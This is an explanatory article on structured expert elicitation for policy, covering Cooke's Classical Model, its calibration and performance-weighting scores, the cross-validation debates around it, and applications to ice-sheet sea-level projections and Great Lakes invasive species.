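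The researchers concluded that this cast some doubt on the value of Delphi's repeated rounds. It is less of a problem for SHELF and IDEA, in which experts also hear each other's arguments. A vet who sees only a group summary can learn that her estimate is unusually high without learning about the infected herd at the market.

Most organisers think that experts need training. When the European Food Safety Authority first tried its version of Delphi, it emailed the experts detailed instructions instead of training them. O'Hagan says their answers showed that they had either not read the instructions or not understood them. The failure led to an online course, although he offers no evidence that the course makes people more accurate.

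Many organisers still don't report training their experts. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (Laura Morgan, Wason and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 41 publications on using expert judgement in clinical trials and found that only 22 reported any training.

Organisers also disagree about when to show experts the existing evidence. SHELF gives them a dossier before they answer, so they don't rely on what they happen to remember. Hemming and colleagues recommend holding background data back until experts have given their first answers, because they suspect that their own participants anchored on it. Both worries are reasonable, but Hemming and colleagues did not test their suggestion.

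### Which procedure is best?

Nobody knows which procedure for running a group of experts works best. O'Hagan explains that a proper test would randomly assign a large number of real experts to different procedures and ask them many questions whose answers later become known. But organisers struggle to find even five or six experts for a single exercise.

In 2021 the *Reference Case Methods* compared 16 sets of guidelines, including those for SHELF and the Classical Model, which weights experts by their scores on test questions. The guidelines agreed on some basics, such as using five to ten experts, trying out the questions first and recording the experts' reasons. They disagreed about whether experts should answer alone or as a group, and the researchers found almost no evidence to settle that question or most of the other choices.

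The researchers still had to recommend something for decisions about which treatments a health service should pay for. They chose a fairly simple procedure:

- Recruit at least five experts with a range of views.
- Train them, and question each one individually, preferably face to face.
- Give them feedback and a chance to revise their answers.
- Average the results with equal weights.

They let the experts discuss the questions only after each has answered individually. This is partly because doctors have little time and a push for consensus can hide real differences.

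More recent reviews have not found the missing evidence. In 2024, Soares and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the 2021 methods, compared five procedures and reported "little to no empirical evidence" for choosing between them. Laura Morgan and colleagues found that more than half of the 41 publications they reviewed used some form of SHELF, but this shows only that it is popular.

Without such evidence, the choice depends on what the government needs. Soares and colleagues suggest asking experts for individual answers when time is short, and for group agreement when so little is known that they need to pool their knowledge. They advise against seeking consensus when the government is deciding whether to pay for more research. Disagreement between experts may then show what the research should try to settle.

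### What it costs, and when to keep it simple

UK government guidance, quoted in *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation* (2025), calls formal elicitation "costly in time and resource". The reef exercise took five weeks by email. Hemming and colleagues think a two-day workshop could replace this if there were money for it. They also suggest recruiting 10 to 12 people per group, because some will drop out.

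Arranging interviews with experts can take much longer than conducting them. Grigore, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *A comparison of two methods for expert elicitation in health technology assessments*, invited 27 cancer and urology specialists to individual interviews. Ten agreed, seven turned up and six completed the task. The interviews lasted 28 minutes on average, but the median wait between invitation and interview was 98 days.

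Organisers can save time by using a full procedure only for the numbers that most affect the final result. The European Food Safety Authority recommends starting with a rough estimate and a likely range for every number. The organiser then varies one number at a time to see how much the result changes. Suppose the cost of compensating farmers depends on the price of a cow, which might vary by 5%, and on the number of infected cattle, which might vary tenfold. It may be worth holding a workshop to estimate the number of infected cattle, but a rough estimate of the price will do.

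*Recommended methods for the collection of clinical expert judgment in rare diseases* (Griffiths, Dunning and colleagues, 2025) gives similar advice for rare diseases, where the same few doctors get asked about everything. In one of its examples, a drug developer used a formal procedure to estimate a treatment's long-term effects and death rates, and ordinary surveys for less important questions.

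A simple average is often enough if the question is clear, the experts answered separately and no plausible answer would change the decision. Suppose a minister will close the cattle markets if more than 20 animals are infected, and five vets estimate 60, 80, 90, 100 and 120. All five estimates lead to the same decision, so a workshop would probably waste everyone's time. But if the vets say 5, 8, 10, 90 and 100, the average of about 43 is still above 20, even though three of the five vets think too few animals are infected to justify closing the markets. Someone should find out what the other two know before the minister decides.

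## Testing experts and weighting their answers

When two vets give far higher estimates than the other three, they may know something the others don't, or they may be bad at estimating. A discussion can bring out what they know, but the organiser has to test them to find out how well they judge their own uncertainty.

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known test at Delft University of Technology in the late 1980s. In his Classical Model, the organiser mixes the questions the government cares about with calibration questions, whose answers the organiser knows or soon will. The organiser then weights the experts by how well they do on the calibration questions.

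### Questions with known answers

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from a study of food-borne illness for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The organisers told 48 experts that 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had been tested for *Salmonella* in 2016, and asked how many were positive; the correct answer was 200.

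Nobody expects the experts to know such a figure. They should know roughly how far off they might be, and they express this with three numbers:

- the 5th percentile, which they think has a 5% chance of being above the true value,
- the 50th percentile, or median, which the true value is equally likely to be above or below, and
- the 95th percentile, which they think has a 5% chance of being below the true value.

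The first and last of these numbers are the ends of a 90% interval.

Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, prefer calibration questions that ask for predictions in the experts' own field. Suppose a government wanted to know in November 2019 what share of European children would be unvaccinated in 2030. If a report containing the figures for 2015 to 2018 was due in December, the organiser could have asked the experts to predict those figures. Unpublished data on past events are the next best source, and past data from a similar subject are the last resort. In one study of a parasite in an oyster species, the combination was too new for any data to exist, so the organisers asked about the same parasite in another oyster species and a related parasite in the same species.

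### Scoring calibration

An expert's three percentiles divide the possible answers to a question into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, the true values should fall into the bins with these probabilities:

p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)

After N questions, the organiser works out the share of true values that fell into each bin. These observed shares are called s. The gap between s and p is

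I(s, p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

where ln is the natural logarithm and an empty bin counts as zero. The result is 0 if the shares match the probabilities exactly, and it grows as they diverge.

Even a well-calibrated expert will have some gap through luck. For such an expert, 2N × I(s, p) approximately follows a standard curve, the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. There are three because the four shares must add up to 1, so any three of them fix the fourth. The calibration score is the chance that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly through luck, calculated as the probability that a variable with this distribution exceeds the expert's value of 2N × I(s, p).

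Suppose Dunn and Clarke, the vets whose foot-and-mouth forecasts were scored earlier, each answer ten calibration questions. For Dunn, the four bins contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true values. For Clarke, who is always overconfident, they contain 4, 2, 1 and 3, so seven of the ten true values are outside his 90% intervals.

| Bin | p | Dunn's s | s × ln(s/p) | Clarke's s | s × ln(s/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
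| Below the 5th percentile | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.069 | 0.4 | 0.832 |
| 5th to 50th | 0.45 | 0.4 | −0.047 | 0.2 | −0.162 |
| 50th to 95th | 0.45 | 0.4 | −0.047 | 0.1 | −0.150 |
| Above the 95th percentile | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.069 | 0.3 | 0.538 |
| **I(s, p)** | | | 0.044 | | 1.057 |
| **2N × I(s, p)** | | | 0.89 | | 21.1 |
| **Calibration score** | | | **0.83** | | **0.0001** |

A well-calibrated expert would do as badly as Clarke about once in 10,000 tests. Dunn's 0.83 is the highest possible score with ten questions, because a score of 1 would require half a true value to fall into each outer bin. An expert needs at least 20 questions to score 1.

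### Scoring informativeness

The calibration score penalises vague experts only lightly. If all ten true values fall inside an expert's 90% intervals, five on each side of the median, the score is still 0.55. So Cooke added a second score to measure informativeness.

For each question, the organiser finds the smallest range that contains every expert's percentiles and the true value, if it is known, and usually extends it by 10% at each end. The score measures how far the expert's answer differs from that of somebody who knows nothing except this range and spreads the probability evenly across it. If r is the share of the range's length that lies in each of the expert's bins, the score for that question is

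p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄)

The organiser then averages this over all the questions.

On a question about a percentage, where the range is 0 to 100, an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 has bins covering 30%, 20%, 20% and 30% of the range, and scores 0.55. An expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 has an interval half as wide and scores about 1.15. *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2022) gives the rule of thumb that halving the width of the interval roughly doubles the score.

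The score depends on how the probability is spread within the interval as well as on the interval's width. Hanea and Nane point out that an expert who answers 15, 17 and 75 also scores 1.15, despite the much wider interval, because 45% of the probability lies between 15 and 17. The score also depends on the rest of the panel, since one expert's wild guess widens the range and makes everybody else look more informative.

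### From scores to weights

An expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by their information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. The organiser then divides each weight by the total so that the weights add up to 1.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.05 and a third vet, Evans, takes the same test.

| Vet | Calibration score | Information score | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
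| Dunn | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 50% |
| Evans | 0.39 | 1.15 | 0.45 | 50% |
| Clarke | 0.0001 | 1.15 | below the cut-off | 0% |

The minister now asks for the chance that more than 100 cattle in the district are infected. Dunn says 30%, Evans 10% and Clarke 80%. With these weights, the combined answer is 20%. With equal weights it would be 40%, mainly because of Clarke's high answer.

Evans made up for a lower calibration score by giving narrower ranges, but Clarke could not have done so. Within a panel, information scores typically vary by a factor of less than three, while calibration scores can differ by a factor of thousands or more. Giving narrower ranges therefore helps only experts who are already reasonably well calibrated.

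The cut-off also removes the incentive to game the test, because with it experts get their best expected score in the long run only by stating what they really believe. The theory doesn't determine where the cut-off should be, and Cooke describes three ways of choosing it. The organiser can use a conventional threshold such as 0.05 or 0.01, set it so low that everybody counts, or try every cut-off and keep the one that gives the combined answer the best score. This last method, called optimisation, usually leaves only one or two experts with any weight.

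Performance weighting seems to conflict with Sutherland and Burgman's advice to use groups. In 12 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke (2017) analysed in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, the performance-weighted answer was that of the best expert alone. Hanea and Nane admit that optimisation makes some analysts nervous, but insist that "weight zero does not mean value zero". Experts given zero weight still help to set the range for each question, and they let analysts check whether the answer would hold without one of the favoured experts.

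### Averaging the right thing

The model averages whole probability distributions, which in the example above meant averaging the vets' probabilities for the same event. Many organisers average the experts' percentiles instead because it is easier, but the results can be very different.

Suppose one expert's 90% interval is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives an interval of 5 to 6, which is just as narrow and almost certainly wrong in both experts' view. Averaging the distributions puts about half the probability around each expert's interval and very little in between. This partly meets O'Hagan's objection that an average may be nobody's opinion, because the minister can see two separate peaks.

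Averaging experts' percentiles gave a calibration score below 0.05 in 18 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, while averaging their distributions with equal weights did so in only one.

Averaging experts' medians also makes best estimates less accurate. The 48 medians for the ground beef question averaged 533, but when the organisers combined the distributions and took the median of the result, they got close to the true figure of 200. Across 570 such questions, Cooke and colleagues found that the errors from averaging medians were typically 1.46 times as large as those from equally weighted distributions, and 1.65 times as large as those from performance-weighted ones. Most of the gain therefore came from combining the distributions, which requires no testing. The extra gain from performance weighting is probably overstated, since the weights appear to come from the same questions.

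### How experts did on the test

Most of the experts in these studies were poorly calibrated. Rongen, Nane and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment*, analysed 49 professional studies with 530 experts and found that only 27% scored above 0.05 for calibration, whereas about 95% would have if they had all been well calibrated. The subjects ranged from sheep scab and volcanoes to food prices after Brexit, so the problem isn't confined to one profession.

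According to *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019), the best calibration score in a panel was also generally at least 10,000 times the worst, and most panels had one or two experts with acceptable scores. The main argument for performance weighting is that if only two people on a panel of ten can judge their own uncertainty, it seems wasteful to give the other eight equal weight.

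Equal weighting works better with overconfident experts than one might expect. When they disagree, the average of their distributions is wide enough to contain the truth most of the time. The equally weighted answer is therefore usually well calibrated but vague. Testing the experts helps if it makes this answer more precise without making it wrong.

### Marking the test twice

Researchers compare the two kinds of weighting by treating each combined answer as if it came from another expert and scoring it on calibration questions. They multiply its calibration and information scores to get a combined score.

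An in-sample comparison uses the same questions to set the weights and to score the result. This favours performance weighting, because the experts given the most weight are those who happened to do well on those questions.

For an out-of-sample comparison, researchers need questions they did not use to set the weights. Ideally these would be the government's real questions, but their answers seldom become known in time. So researchers use cross-validation, in which they set the weights on some of the calibration questions and score the result on the rest. With ten questions, they can set the weights on eight and test them on the other two, then average the results over all 45 ways of choosing the eight.

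| Comparison | Studies | Performance weighting had the better combined score |
|---|---|---|
| In-sample, 2006 to March 2015 | 33 | 32 |
| In-sample, 2006 to 2021 | 58 | 53 |
| Cross-validation, 2006 to March 2015 | 33 | 26 |
| Cross-validation, later set | 49 | 42 |

These sets overlap, so the later figures update the earlier ones rather than independently confirming them. Still, if the two methods were equally good, performance weighting would win at least 26 of 33 comparisons about one time in a thousand, and at least 42 of 49 less than one time in five million.

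The advantage of performance weighting shrinks a lot in cross-validation. In Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the performance-weighted score was typically 3.4 times the equally weighted score in-sample but only 1.4 times out-of-sample. In one study, on the effectiveness of surgical procedures, performance weighting scored higher than equal weighting in-sample but lower in cross-validation, however they divided the questions.

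The combined score also hides performance weighting's worse calibration. In cross-validation of the 49 studies, the average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. Performance weighting still had the higher combined score because its answers were much more informative. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, concluded that performance weighting is "more statistically accurate and more informative", but the cross-validation results support only the claim about informativeness.

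Cooke and his colleagues reasonably consider the loss of calibration modest, since a perfectly calibrated expert would average about 0.5. A minister choosing between two drugs may gladly accept that loss in return for a range half as wide, but one deciding how high to build a flood barrier may prefer the wider range, because a range that leaves out the actual flood height could lead to a barrier that is too low.

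Performance weighting also helps more when the panel includes a well-calibrated expert. When the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, the performance-weighted combined score in cross-validation was typically 2.1 times the equally weighted one. When the best expert's calibration score was below 0.5, the ratio was only 1.2.

### Clemen's objection

Robert Clemen was the first to ask whether the Classical Model worked out-of-sample. In 2008 he left out one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others, and tested the result on the omitted question. Performance weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng extended this method to 28 studies and found that performance weighting was significantly better, then to 40 studies and found no significant difference.

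Cooke replies that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weighting, and Colson and Cooke explain why with the example of a coin. One expert puts the chance of heads at 80%, and another puts it at 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both have done equally well, so each gets half the weight and their combined estimate is 50%, which fits the results.

When the researcher leaves out one of the tails, the remaining tosses contain one more head than tails, so the expert who favours heads gets four times the weight of the other. The combined chance of heads becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, leaving 32% for tails. The researcher then tests this forecast on the toss left out, which was tails. Leaving out a head causes the same problem in reverse. Over ten tosses, the combination appears to fit the results about 100 times worse than it really does.

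The example is extreme, because real experts are rarely exact opposites, but the same problem can affect them. Leaving out a question that an expert answered well can lower that expert's weight on that very question, where a higher weight would have helped. Holding back two questions in ten may have some of the same effect, so the later cross-validation results could slightly understate how well performance weighting works.

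Another worry is that Cooke co-wrote most of the evidence for his own method, while Clemen, Lin and Cheng, working separately from him, got mixed results. Colson and Cooke report that Lin and Cheng's figures differ a lot from those of the standard software. They also found and corrected errors in the cross-validation program they had taken over from other researchers. The data are public, so anyone can recalculate the results.

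### Ten questions are not many

Most studies use about ten calibration questions, which is enough to detect Clarke's poor calibration but not to make fine distinctions. Suppose four of the ten true values fall outside an expert's 90% intervals, two on each side, and the other six are split evenly above and below the expert's medians. Only one should fall outside, so this expert is probably overconfident. But the calibration score is 0.10, which passes the usual cut-off.

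The gap between Dunn and Evans may not mean much either. Hanea and Nane describe two experts with exactly these scores who gave identical 90% intervals. The two experts differed only in four medians, and the one with the lower score got those four exactly right. The method counts a true value that equals the median as falling in the bin below it, so the true values looked unevenly split around this expert's medians.

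Cooke accepts that ten questions can identify only large differences between experts, but argues that the differences within panels are usually large. This is a good reason to trust the method when it gives Clarke no weight, but a weaker reason for using it to choose between two experts who both pass.

In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, Cooke and colleagues calculated the experts' weights from every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them the share ranged from none of the weight to all of it, depending on the questions used. Cooke and colleagues conclude that cross-validation supports performance weighting as a method but not the particular weights in any one study, and a minister has only one study to rely on.

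More test questions would help. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten, but Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 if the experts are attending a workshop of at least a day and have no more than 35 real questions to answer. Colson and Cooke suggest cross-validating within each study, and returning to equal weights if performance weighting does better only on the questions used to set the weights. This seems sensible, although the cross-validation is not very reliable with ten questions.

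### Are the differences between experts just luck?

If all the experts on a panel were equally good, some would still do better than others because of tiredness, distraction or a lucky choice of questions, and performance weighting would reward luck. Cooke and colleagues scrambled panels to test whether this happens.

For a panel of 15 experts who each answered ten questions, the researchers create a scrambled expert by choosing a member at random for each question and using that member's answer. They create a second scrambled expert from the remaining answers, and continue until they have used every answer once. This mixes good and bad experts together, so any remaining differences between the scrambled experts are due to luck. The researchers did this 1,000 times for each of the 49 studies and compared the scores with those of the real panel.

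If differences between experts were due only to luck, a real panel's average calibration score would be higher than those of 95% of its scrambled versions in only two or three of the 49 studies. It was higher in 20. Scrambling was especially unlikely to produce scores as low as those of the worst real experts, which suggests that some experts consistently do badly. But Cooke and his colleagues estimate that luck may explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

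They also argue that if luck can't explain the differences, equal weighting can't be as good as performance weighting. That doesn't follow, because even if experts may really differ in skill, weights based on poor measurements of those differences can do more harm than good. The scrambling test shows that there are differences worth measuring, but only comparisons between combined answers can show whether ten questions measure them well enough.

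### Calibration questions and real ones

The Classical Model assumes that experts who do well on calibration questions will also do well on the government's questions. The psychologists Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe doubted this. They argued that weighting experts unequally was unlikely to help much, because it is so hard to construct a valid measure of the relevant expertise. In a reply, *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), Cooke objected that the extensive public data on experts' performance had "played no role in their evaluation".

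The reply is partly fair, but the data can't settle the matter because they show only that doing well on some calibration questions predicts doing well on others. Calibration questions usually concern things somebody has already measured or soon will, whereas governments commission these studies because nobody can measure what they want to know. An expert might be excellent at estimating the results of last year's *Salmonella* tests and no better than anyone else at predicting how a new disease will spread.

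Hanea and Nane, who favour the method, say that researchers do not yet know how well experts can apply their knowledge to neighbouring subjects. They also cite studies in which experts who were better at giving percentiles tended to be worse at judging how two uncertain quantities depend on each other. They therefore recommend asking the calibration questions in exactly the same form as the real ones, and avoiding any that only test memory.

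The method also takes time and needs a capable analyst. Writing good calibration questions requires close knowledge of the subject, and Cooke and colleagues warn that officials who can't explain the method to their superiors are unlikely to adopt it. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* recommends equal weights, which are a reasonable default when nobody can find good calibration questions. When good questions are available, leaving them out is hard to justify, since the organiser can calculate the answer with both equal and performance-based weights and show the minister how much the weighting matters.

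### Changing the scoring rule

Cooke's calibration score counts how many true values fall into each bin but ignores where in the bin they fall. Rongen and colleagues tried four other measures on the same 49 studies. Whether most experts passed at the 5% level depended partly on the measure. With the model's standard way of filling in each expert's distribution, the share who passed ranged from 27% with Cooke's measure to 62% with the most lenient one.

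Performance weighting still gave better calibrated answers than equal weighting on every measure except one, though only in-sample. That measure rewards experts for giving ranges that are too wide, and Rongen and colleagues advise against using it.

When the researchers let every expert count, weights based on one measure generally did about as well when judged by another, but optimised weights often did significantly worse. For example, when judged by Cooke's measure, optimised weights scored 0.55 on average if they had been set using that measure, but only 0.38 to 0.43 if they had been set using one of the others. Equal weights scored 0.32. The choice of measure, a technical detail that the minister may never hear about, can therefore affect which one or two experts are favoured.

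For the bachelor's thesis *Robustness and Discrepancy Analysis in Expert Judgment Studies* at Delft, de Nooy (2025) removed experts and calibration questions one at a time to see how much the calibration scores of the combined answers changed. The scores were more stable in studies with more experts. More questions helped with some weighting methods but made no clear difference with others.

### Morgan's case against combining

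Morgan often prefers not to combine experts' answers, because any average, weighted or not, can hide the range of opinion he chose the experts to represent. This matters most when the experts disagree about how the world works and not just about a number.

Suppose three engineers think a flood wall should be one metre high, and two think it should be three metres because they have a different theory of how the river behaves. A wall built to the average of their answers would be 1.8 metres high. If the three are right, that is almost twice the height needed, and if the two are right, the town still floods. Calibration questions may not help, because both groups might predict ordinary river levels equally well and disagree only about a flood that nobody has seen.

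Morgan would instead work through the decision separately with each expert's answers. If they all lead to the same choice, the disagreement doesn't matter and no average is needed. If they don't, the minister needs to know that and hear the reasons. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river restoration, similarly suggests that large differences between experts may reflect different schools of thought, and that it may be best to analyse how each school affects the result.

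Keeping the experts' answers separate becomes impractical when a decision depends on many uncertain quantities. If ten experts each judge six quantities, there are a million possible combinations of answers, or ten if each combination uses only one expert's answers. A minister who receives ten separate answers and no average will still give some experts more weight than others, probably based on reputation. An organiser can guard against this by showing the separate answers next to a combined one and stating how each expert did on the test.

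## Where expert elicitation has informed policy

Governments pay for this testing and weighting because they hope to make better decisions. An elicitation can succeed in three separate ways: its estimates can be accurate, decision makers can use them, and the decisions can be better as a result. For example, ministers may not read an accurate forecast, or may rely on one that turns out to be wrong.

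Researchers have questioned experts about sea level several times and argued about the results in print. A town planning a sea wall needs to know how high the sea might be in 2100, and the largest uncertainty is how much ice Greenland and Antarctica will lose. In 2007 the IPCC left rapid changes in ice flow out of its projections because no model could represent them. In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, which represents national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures and, according to the climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2013), recommended formal expert elicitation for key results "where practical".

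### Fourteen experts and 84 centimetres

The glaciologist Jonathan Bamber and the hazard specialist Willy Aspinall, both of the University of Bristol, had already begun an expert elicitation. In 2010 they invited 26 leading experts to answer questions about the ice sheets of Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica. Fourteen replied, and 13 of them answered the same questions again in 2012.

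In *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise from the ice sheets*, Bamber and Aspinall (2013) weighted the experts by their scores on calibration questions. The weighted answers gave a median contribution from the ice sheets of 5.4 mm a year in 2100. To estimate the cumulative rise from the ice sheets, Bamber and Aspinall assumed that the rate would climb steadily from the previous decade's 0.9 mm a year, which averages about 3 mm a year for 90 years. They reported a median of 29 cm (90% interval 10 to 84 cm). Including melting glaciers and the expansion of warmer seawater gave a range of 33 to 132 cm for the total rise.

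Between the two surveys, the upper limit for West Antarctica's contribution rose from 10.5 to 16.9 mm a year, while the central estimate barely changed. The experts had become more worried about a rapid retreat without thinking it likely. They were also very unsure whether the recent ice losses were a long-term trend or natural variation. When their answers were weighted by their performance, the probability of a long-term trend was 34% in 2010 and 50% in 2012.

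The IPCC's 2013 report gave a lower range for the ice sheets, 6 to 35 cm by 2100 with high emissions. It called this range "likely", meaning that it had at least a two in three chance of containing the result. The report added that sea level could rise several tenths of a metre more if parts of the Antarctic ice sheet collapsed, but gave no probability for this. Clark, Church and two colleagues, who had all helped to write the IPCC's chapter on sea level, explained why in *Recent progress in understanding and projecting regional and global mean sea-level change* (2015). They wrote that nobody could reliably quantify the probability of larger losses, and that they had "low confidence" in conclusions based on expert elicitation.

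### Did a few experts decide the answer?

Other critics accepted the use of experts but objected to how their estimates were combined. De Vries and van de Wal (2015), in *How to interpret expert judgment assessments of 21st century sea-level rise*, pointed out that the weighted upper limits for both parts of Antarctica were far above what most of the panel had said. A few experts with very high estimates had also received high weights. When de Vries and van de Wal weighted all the experts equally and combined their estimates using a different method, the 95th percentile fell from 84 to 53 cm.

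They also showed how much the upper limit depended on the analysts. The experts had given only three percentiles for each quantity, so the analysts had to choose a curve to fill in the rest. Depending on the curve, the same answers could produce a 95th percentile anywhere from about 70 to 120 cm. *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections about Antarctic ice sheet responses* likewise found that projections for Antarctica depended considerably on how researchers interpreted the experts' answers, especially at the extremes.

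In *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"*, Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) replied that the alternative method amounted to averaging the experts' percentiles, which has a poor record. They also noted that climate scientists already give more weight to models that reproduce past temperatures well, and saw no reason to treat experts differently.

The 53 cm figure is a questionable upper limit because it is roughly what the median expert would have given. If two experts in ten are sure that the ice will add more than a metre, averaging all ten experts' probabilities equally gives at least about a 20% chance of that happening, even if the median expert thinks it impossible. De Vries and van de Wal reported the disagreement as a band from 38 to 77 cm around their figure, but a planner could easily overlook it.

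Their complaint about the weights is harder to dismiss. Bamber and Aspinall had used only four calibration questions, which gave them little basis for giving some experts much more weight than others. An expert whose 90% intervals missed two of the four answers, one falling above its interval and one below, would still have a calibration score of about 0.25, well above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Bamber and Aspinall admitted they would have liked more questions.

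### The larger panel

The next elicitation had 16 calibration questions. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, held two-day workshops in the United States and Britain with 22 experts. The experts estimated how much snow would build up on each ice sheet, how much meltwater would run off and how much ice would flow into the sea. They did this for a world 2°C warmer than before industrialisation and for one 5°C warmer, so they didn't have to guess future emissions.

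| Ice sheets' contribution to sea level | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, warming towards 2°C | 10 cm | 1 to 27 cm |
| By 2050, warming towards 5°C | 12 cm | 1 to 38 cm |
| By 2100, 2°C | 26 cm | 3 to 81 cm |
| By 2100, 5°C | 51 cm | 7 to 178 cm |
| By 2200, 5°C | 130 cm | 5 to 750 cm |

With 5°C of warming, the 95th percentile for total sea-level rise by 2100, from all causes, was more than two metres. Bamber and colleagues said this was over twice the IPCC's 2013 upper figure of 98 cm. That comparison is unfair to the IPCC, because 98 cm was only the top of its likely range. When Bamber and colleagues compared the same percentile at the same level of warming, the top of the likely range for the ice sheets' contribution was 94 cm, still much higher than the IPCC's 35 cm.

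The experts also judged whether bad outcomes would occur together. Suppose each of the three ice sheets has a 5% chance of exceeding a high limit. The chance that all three do so is 1 in 8,000 (0.05³) if they behave independently, and 1 in 20 if they always exceed their limits together. The experts thought some extremes were linked, and including these links raised the estimates by roughly 15%.

Only eight experts had calibration scores above the cut-off of 0.01, and two of them held 58% of the weight. This is the panel whose weights changed so much when Cooke and colleagues left out a few questions. The criticism that the result depends on a few experts applies here too, but in the opposite direction, because favouring the best-scoring experts lowered the estimates. In a simplified calculation for 5°C of warming, Bamber and colleagues got a median of 81 cm when all the experts counted equally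 and 51 cm when only the top two counted. The 95th percentile fell from 177 to 130 cm.

The American and European panels, analysed separately, also had similar medians for 2100, at 44 and 42 cm. Their 95th percentiles were further apart, at 166 and 198 cm. (These figures leave out about 8 cm for the rate at which the ice sheets were already losing ice.)

The workshops also had problems with wording. Bamber and colleagues left out the answers of two experts who had misunderstood part of the questionnaire. Four others had counted all the ice that would flow into the sea, including ice below the waterline that seawater would replace. One of those four had a large weight, so the researchers used a computer model to correct that expert's answers.

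### The ice cliffs

Another objection is that high estimates depend on one disputed mechanism. Floating ice shelves hold back much of Antarctica's ice. If the shelves break up, they may leave ice cliffs so tall that the cliffs collapse under their own weight and expose taller ones behind them. Glaciologists call this marine ice cliff instability, and they disagree about whether it will matter this century.

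Bamber and colleagues compared the experts' estimates for Antarctica with projections from a model run with and without collapsing ice cliffs. The estimates were higher than the projections without cliff collapse but much lower than those with it, which suggests that the experts as a group gave the mechanism some weight without accepting its most extreme results. In *Ice Sheet and Climate Processes Driving the Uncertainty in Projections* (2022), the same team reported that the main uncertainties this century were how much of Greenland's surface would melt and how well ice shelves would hold back Antarctica's glaciers.

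The worst outcomes depend more on Antarctica. With 5°C of warming, it supplies about half of the average contribution in 2100, but more than two-thirds in the worst tenth of cases. If research showed that its ice is more stable than the experts thought, the median might not change much, but the upper limit could fall a lot. One panel member, Robert DeConto, had co-written a prominent study of collapsing cliffs. The published scores list experts only by number, so outsiders can't tell whether his answers received any weight.

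Later research has not settled the matter. In 2021 the IPCC still had low confidence in projections that included collapsing cliffs. The Antarctic Environments Portal reports that by 2025 satellites showed ice loss in parts of East Antarctica, particularly around the Totten and Denman glaciers, though early observations had suggested the region was in balance. The workshops had assumed that East Antarctica was neither gaining nor losing ice overall between 2000 and 2010. Losses in some areas are a reason to take the upper estimates seriously, though they don't prove that assumption wrong.

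Nobody can score the main forecasts yet, because the earliest is for 2050. Even then, a single outcome could not show whether a 90% interval was well calibrated. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* adds that it is hard to test experts on processes nobody has observed, such as the collapse of an ice sheet.

### What the IPCC did with the estimates

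The IPCC used the elicitation in its 2021 report but kept it apart from the main projections. According to RealClimate (2021), those projections put the likely sea-level rise by 2100 at close to a metre with high emissions and about half a metre if countries kept to the Paris climate agreement. The IPCC showed the elicitation separately, next to projections that included collapsing ice cliffs, and shaded both to mark low confidence. It described the spread between the different projections as "deep uncertainty", meaning that scientists could not agree on which models to use or how probable the outcomes were.

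The report also warned that, with high emissions, an unlikely combination of ice sheet changes could add more than another metre of sea-level rise by 2100. The elicitation and a survey of 106 sea-level experts both helped inform this warning. The elicitation therefore influenced the advice that governments received, although readers who looked only at the main projections would have missed the warning.

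Cooke thinks the IPCC's approach suits the wrong kind of decision. In Resources' *iceman cometh*, he argues that people who have to reach agreement will concentrate on likely outcomes, where agreement is easier, while someone managing a risk also needs to know about the unlikely ones. This is a good reason to publish the experts' upper estimates, but not evidence that they are accurate. Showing them separately, with a warning, seems a fair compromise.

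Aspinall told the University of Bristol that he hoped the results would make decision makers more aware of a possible large rise in sea level. The published accounts of the elicitation include no example of a sea wall built higher because of it.

### Carp and ships in the Great Lakes

Asian carp have spread through the Mississippi river system, and the American authorities must choose between several kinds of barrier and control to keep them out of the Great Lakes. Colson and Cooke describe research, funded by two US government agencies, in which experts estimated what the carp might do to the lakes and how well different strategies would stop them from becoming established. If the carp are kept out, the forecasts of damage will remain untested.

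The same research programme studied species that ships had already brought in through the St Lawrence Seaway, which connects the lakes to the Atlantic. Officials could work out how much the seaway saved in transport costs, but not how much damage the invaders had done. Nine experts estimated what fishing and the cost of using lake water would have been like without them. The researchers calculated these median annual losses:

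- $5.3 million for commercial fishing,
- $106 million for sport fishing, and
- $27 million for power stations, waterworks and other users of lake water.

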